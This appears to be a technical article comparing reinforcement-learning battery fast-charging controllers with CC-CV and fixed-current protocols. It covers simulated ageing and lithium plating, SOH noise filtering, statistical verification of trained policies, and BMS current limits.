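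Ageing is hard to model because a small error in the wear per cycle adds up over hundreds of cycles, and checking a predicted lifetime takes months of real cycling. The settings also matter a great deal. ScienceBlog reports that in Yuan and Zou's 2025 simulations, an LG M50 charged by CC-CV lasted 572 equivalent full cycles, and charging took 24.15 minutes on average. In the 2026 study, CC-CV took 26.20 minutes and the simulated LG M50 lasted 902 cycles. Slightly gentler charging may explain part of that 58% increase, but probably not all.

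Simulating whole lifetimes also takes a lot of computing. In *LLMs as Representation Generators for Gradient‐Free Scientific Optimization*, Lei, Brosa Planella and colleagues (2026) saved time by raising some of the degradation rates in their simulator. They checked that the ranking of charging protocols stayed the same at normal rates. A correct ranking identifies the better of two protocols, but both could still be unsafe. Lei and colleagues say using their protocols on physical cells would require calibrating the model, screening for safety and testing on cells.

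A designer can prepare for some of these errors by varying the simulated cell. Touloujian (2024), in *Aging-Aware Control and Verification of Li-Ion Battery Systems*, drew new cell parameters at random for each training charge, so the policy had to work for all of them. This helps when the simulator has the right equations and slightly wrong parameter values, but not when it lacks a mechanism. For example, if none of the simulated cells can plate lithium, the agent never learns to avoid plating.

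A good optimiser with a wrong model can do worse than no optimiser. Yuan and Zou cite earlier work in which an optimal controller wore the cell out faster than CC-CV because its model didn't adapt to the cell's age.

### Training over a whole simulated lifetime

Yuan and Zou responded by letting the simulated cell keep its damage from one charge to the next, instead of starting each charge with a fresh cell. Yuan and colleagues did the same in 2026 and replaced a training cell only when its state of health fell below 0.7. Their TD3 agent learned from 2,000 charges, each from a state of charge of 0.2 to 0.8.

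Those 2,000 charges would have been hard on a real cell. The agent's score per charge started at about −250 and settled near −100 after about 600 charges. Around the 500th charge, the charging time briefly fell to almost zero. Even a cell worn to an SOH of 0.7 needs more than 12 minutes for this charge at the maximum of 10 A, so those charges must have stopped early, perhaps at the simulator's voltage cut-off of 4.5 V.

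The agent had no measurement of plating, so its reward used voltage as a stand-in:

$$r_{\text{volt}}=-5\,\max\{0,\;V-V_{\text{soft}}(SOH)\}.$$

Here $V_{\text{soft}}$ is the cut-off voltage for the cell's age, from a curve like Yuan and Zou's. It rises slightly as the cell ages, probably because the cell's growing resistance adds to the terminal voltage. Yuan and colleagues saw the same upward trend in a real three-electrode cell, though of a different type. Yuan and Zou say that each new type of battery would need its own curve, measured by rebuilding electrodes from commercial cells into three-electrode cells.

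The voltage penalty is fairly weak. It subtracts 0.25 points per step when the voltage exceeds $V_{\text{soft}}$ by 0.05 V, while a separate penalty on the current subtracts 0.55 points per step at 5 A and 1.56 at 10 A. When Yuan and colleagues removed the voltage penalty, the cell's average lifetime over three training runs fell by only 2.5%, well within the variation between runs. Removing the penalties on current and on the ageing trend reduced it by 12%. The voltage penalty did lower the average peak voltage, from 4.29 V to 4.26 V.

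The age-dependent cut-off needs an estimate of SOH, and real estimates are noisy. With 2% noise, a cell with a true SOH of 0.90 will often read anywhere between 0.86 and 0.94. One remedy is an exponential moving average, which gives each new reading a small weight:

$$\widehat{SOH}_t=0.02\,SOH_{\text{measured}}+0.98\,\widehat{SOH}_{t-1}.$$

If the errors are independent, this reduces 2% noise to about 0.2%. The estimate lags by about 50 steps, or 17 minutes, which hardly matters for a quantity that changes over months. The alternative is a Kalman filter, which calculates the weight of each reading from the known noise level and the expected rate of ageing.

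The table compares the chargers at 2% noise. A cell's life ends at an SOH of 0.8.

| Charger | Average charge | Equivalent full cycles | Compared with CC-CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-CV | 26.20 minutes | 902 | |
| Three fixed currents in turn | 26.86 minutes | 1,074 | +19.1% |
| Model predictive control | 23.06 minutes | 875 | −3.0% |
| TD3, simpler reward, raw SOH | 24.88 minutes | 679 | −24.7% |
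| TD3, simpler reward, moving average | 24.79 minutes | 1,017 | +12.7% |
| TD3, full reward, moving average | 25.97 minutes | 1,096 | +21.4% |
| TD3, full reward, Kalman filter | 26.03 minutes | 1,071 | +18.7% |

Filtering made a large difference to the learned charger. However, a charger that applies 9 A, then 7 A, then 4 A, with no learning, did nearly as well as the best agent. The agent achieved 2% more cycles and a 3% shorter charge.

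The 21.4% also comes from one trained policy. Yuan and colleagues repeated the training five times for the Kalman version, and at 2% noise those policies averaged 1,018 cycles, 13% more than CC-CV but fewer than the three fixed currents gave.

At 5% noise, the Kalman version averaged 1,129 cycles over five training runs, 25% more than CC-CV. Worse measurements are unlikely to make a battery last longer, and the difference between the two noise levels could be chance (p = 0.056). A single run with the moving average reached 970 cycles, a gain of 7.5%. That isn't a clean test of the noise, because the 5% version also lacked the reward term for current and ageing. The lifetime benefit seems to persist with noisy estimates. It also persisted in a harder test of the Kalman policies, with a constant 1% bias, correlated errors and only one SOH update per cycle.

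How much of this would hold for a real cell depends almost entirely on the plating model. By the end of its life, the cell in the Kalman version had lost 0.889 Ah to plating and only 0.035 Ah to SEI growth. The simulator treats plated lithium as permanently lost, but Shen and colleagues found that some of it returns to the graphite at low current. The simulated cell also stayed at a constant temperature.

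The charger reduced plating but didn't prevent it. Plating can begin when the anode overpotential falls below zero, and the lowest value in a charge averaged −0.082 V over the cell's life, compared with −0.102 V for CC-CV. Yuan and colleagues accept some plating and offer no formal proof of safety.

### Learning on laboratory cells

According to New Energy World, the researchers behind this charger say they still need to validate it in real-world conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Health-Aware Charging Regulation in Lithium-Ion Batteries*, Zhong, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a different charger on a model that includes both plating and cracks in the electrode particles, then tested it experimentally. They report fast charging with less ageing than conventional methods. This is encouraging for simulator training, but an experiment of this kind tests the finished policy,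 and only on the cells and at the temperatures used in the laboratory.

An agent could also explore on laboratory cells. The main drawback is probably the time it takes. In Yuan and colleagues' test cycle, the cell charges slowly to an SOC of 0.2, charges quickly to 0.8, discharges and rests for an hour. Each cycle takes about two and three-quarter hours, so 2,000 of them on a single cell tester would take seven and a half months. Yuan and Zou's simulated training took around 22 hours on a desktop computer, according to ScienceBlog.

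Testing 40 cells in parallel would cut testing from seven and a half months to about six days, since TD3 can learn from pooled records. But each cell would go through only 50 charges, too few to teach the agent much about old cells. Parallel testing can't speed up ageing, which is the part of the simulator that most needs replacing with real data.

A charging agent can learn from both simulations and real cells. Researchers have trained one in experiments with 600 charge-discharge cycles per battery, in which the agent sometimes chose its action at random. To keep it away from the riskiest actions on real cells, they also transferred what it had learned from simulated data, and they found the transfer effective. With this approach, the simulator only has to rule out the worst currents, and the experiments can find the exact limits. A simulator that doesn't model plating would still fail at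 this in the cold, where one of the worst currents can look harmless in voltage and temperature.

Researchers can also search for a good charging protocol on real cells without reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues describe how Attia and colleagues (2020) used machine learning to search a large set of fast-charging protocols experimentally. Their method used feedback from a cell's early cycles instead of running every cell to the end of its life.

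In a search like this, the algorithm chooses a whole protocol before the charge begins, then uses the result to choose the next one. A laboratory can make this safe more easily than reinforcement learning, because engineers can inspect each protocol in advance and no random noise changes it during the charge. The drawback is that the winning protocol is fixed. *Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Optimization of Battery Fast-Charging Protocols* gives adaptation as the advantage of reinforcement learning over methods such as Bayesian optimisation. Li and colleagues describe more recent work as moving from a single optimised protocol towards adaptation over the battery's life.

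### Checking a trained policy before use

Average results are weak evidence about rare failures. Touloujian therefore tested a trained charging agent on thousands of simulated charges and calculated how far the results should hold for new ones. The agent used DDPG to charge a simulated 3.4 Ah Panasonic cell at up to 2.5C, with limits of 4.2 V and 35 °C. Each test charge used random cell parameters and started from a random voltage and temperature.

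The method turns each charge into a string of symbols. One symbol gives the SOC, divided into 19 bands, and the others record whether voltage, temperature and a measure of ageing were within bounds. The method then cuts these strings into short overlapping sequences, joins them into a map of everything the charger might do, and checks that every path leads to an SOC of at least 0.8 and that none passes through an unsafe state.

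The map might still lack some behaviour that the test charges happened not to show. The guarantee puts a bound on this:

$$\mathbb P^N\Big[\,\mathbb P\big[\text{a new charge follows the map}\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon\,\Big]\ge 1-\beta.$$

$N$ is the number of test charges, and $\beta$, the risk that the test charges were misleading, is one in a million. The bound $\varepsilon$ gets smaller if many charges produce few different sequences. If the last few thousand charges added almost nothing to the map, the next one probably won't either.

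The first charger failed the check. Nearly all the overheating came from charges that started at a low voltage, and the worst voltage violations came from charges that started at a high one. Touloujian therefore trained two more agents for those cases and used the starting voltage to choose among the agents.

| Charger | Charges with a violation | Highest voltage | Highest temperature | Time to 90% |
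|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-CV | 93.14% | 4.297 V | 39.7 °C | 39.6 minutes |
| One agent | 6.88% | 4.224 V | 38.5 °C | 35.0 minutes |
| Three agents | 0.984% | 4.218 V | 36.2 °C | 31.7 minutes |

The CC-CV figure is so high because that charger started at 2.5C and did not account for temperature. Comparing one agent with three is more useful. Using three agents removed most of the remaining violations and also shortened the charge.

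Even so, the three-agent charger didn't pass at the original limits, so the guarantee applies to slightly looser ones, set just beyond the worst values in the test charges. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.055, at least 94.5% of new charges should stay within these looser limits. Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues later reached 99.956% with more simulated charges.

All of these percentages are for simulated cells. The ageing measure covers SEI growth, so a charger could pass the check and still plate lithium on a real anode. Touloujian also notes that retraining on failures may never produce a charger that passes, since nobody has shown that such a charger exists.

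A laboratory can run a simpler version of the check on real cells. If 300 independent charges all stay within the limits, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar charges would exceed them. Charges of the same cell aren't independent, so the laboratory would need to test many cells, including old ones.

### Limits that the learner cannot change

The remaining protection is a BMS that can overrule the policy. Li and colleagues propose that it calculate a separate maximum current for each hazard and apply the smallest:

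$$I_{\text{allowed}}=\min\{I_{\text{voltage}},\,I_{\text{temperature}},\,I_{\text{plating}},\,I_{\text{power}},\,I_{\text{imbalance}},\,I_{\text{uncertainty}}\}.$$

The policy may choose any current up to this value. If a sensor fails or the estimates become too uncertain, the BMS reduces the current or returns to a cautious profile that engineers have validated.

Suppose a policy requests 9 A per cell for a cold pack of 5 Ah cells. The cells rest at 3.75 V and have a resistance of 0.060 ohms. Their average SOC is 0.50, but the fullest cell is at 0.55, and that estimate could be wrong by 0.10. For plating, the BMS uses the SOC values that Shen and colleagues measured, as if these were the same cells.

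| Limit | Reason | At 10 °C | At 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.45 V below the 4.2 V ceiling | 7.5 A | 7.5 A |
| Temperature | Far below the ceiling | 10 A | 10 A |
| Plating | Average cell at 0.50 | 5 A | 5 A |
| Pack power | The charger's maximum | 8 A | 8 A |
| Imbalance | Fullest cell at 0.55 | 4 A | 5 A |
| Uncertainty | Fullest cell may be at 0.65 | 2 A | 5 A |

At 10 °C, lithium began plating in Shen and colleagues' cell at an SOC of 0.628 when it was charged at 0.8C (4 A). A cell that may be at 0.65 can't safely take even that current, so the BMS falls back to a cautious 2 A. At 20 °C, the cell tolerated 1C up to an SOC of 0.684, so the BMS raises the limit to 5 A. A BMS with only the usual voltage and temperature limits would have allowed 7.5 A at both temperatures. Li and colleagues therefore have the BMS assess whether to preheat a cold pack before it allows fast charging.

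In this example, the limits set the charging speed, so the policy has little left to decide beyond whether to charge below them to reduce wear. This is the same selector rule with two extra terms, one for differences between cells and one for uncertainty in the estimates.

Li and colleagues also advise against letting a safety-critical controller change itself in a car. A new version should first run in shadow mode, where it calculates currents without applying them. Engineers would then test it and release it as a signed, reversible update. Shadow mode can safely reveal errors in a new policy, but it can't replace exploration. If the new policy suggests 8 A and the old one applies 6 A, the car records only how the cell responded to 6 A.

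These limits depend on estimates, and the plating limit is again the least reliable because the BMS has to calculate it from a model or a table. If engineers use the same model to train the policy and set the limit, one error in the model can make both wrong. An independent limit based on laboratory measurements would be safer, as long as someone updates it for older cells.

A temperature limit can miss heat inside a cell. Li and colleagues cite measurements in which a 3.5 Ah high-energy cell exceeded 70 °C internally during a 20-minute discharge, while a high-power cell stayed below about 50 °C in a shorter high-rate test. They also say that a single high-temperature threshold often triggers a warning too late, and they would combine it with other signs, such as a fast temperature rise, a change in impedance or one cell's voltage drifting away from the others.

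Limits on the current at each moment also can't stop a policy from gradually wearing out a battery. In Yuan and colleagues' simulations, the agent that used raw SOH readings stayed within the hard voltage limit on every charge counted in the results. Its cell still wore out after 679 cycles, compared with 902 under CC-CV.
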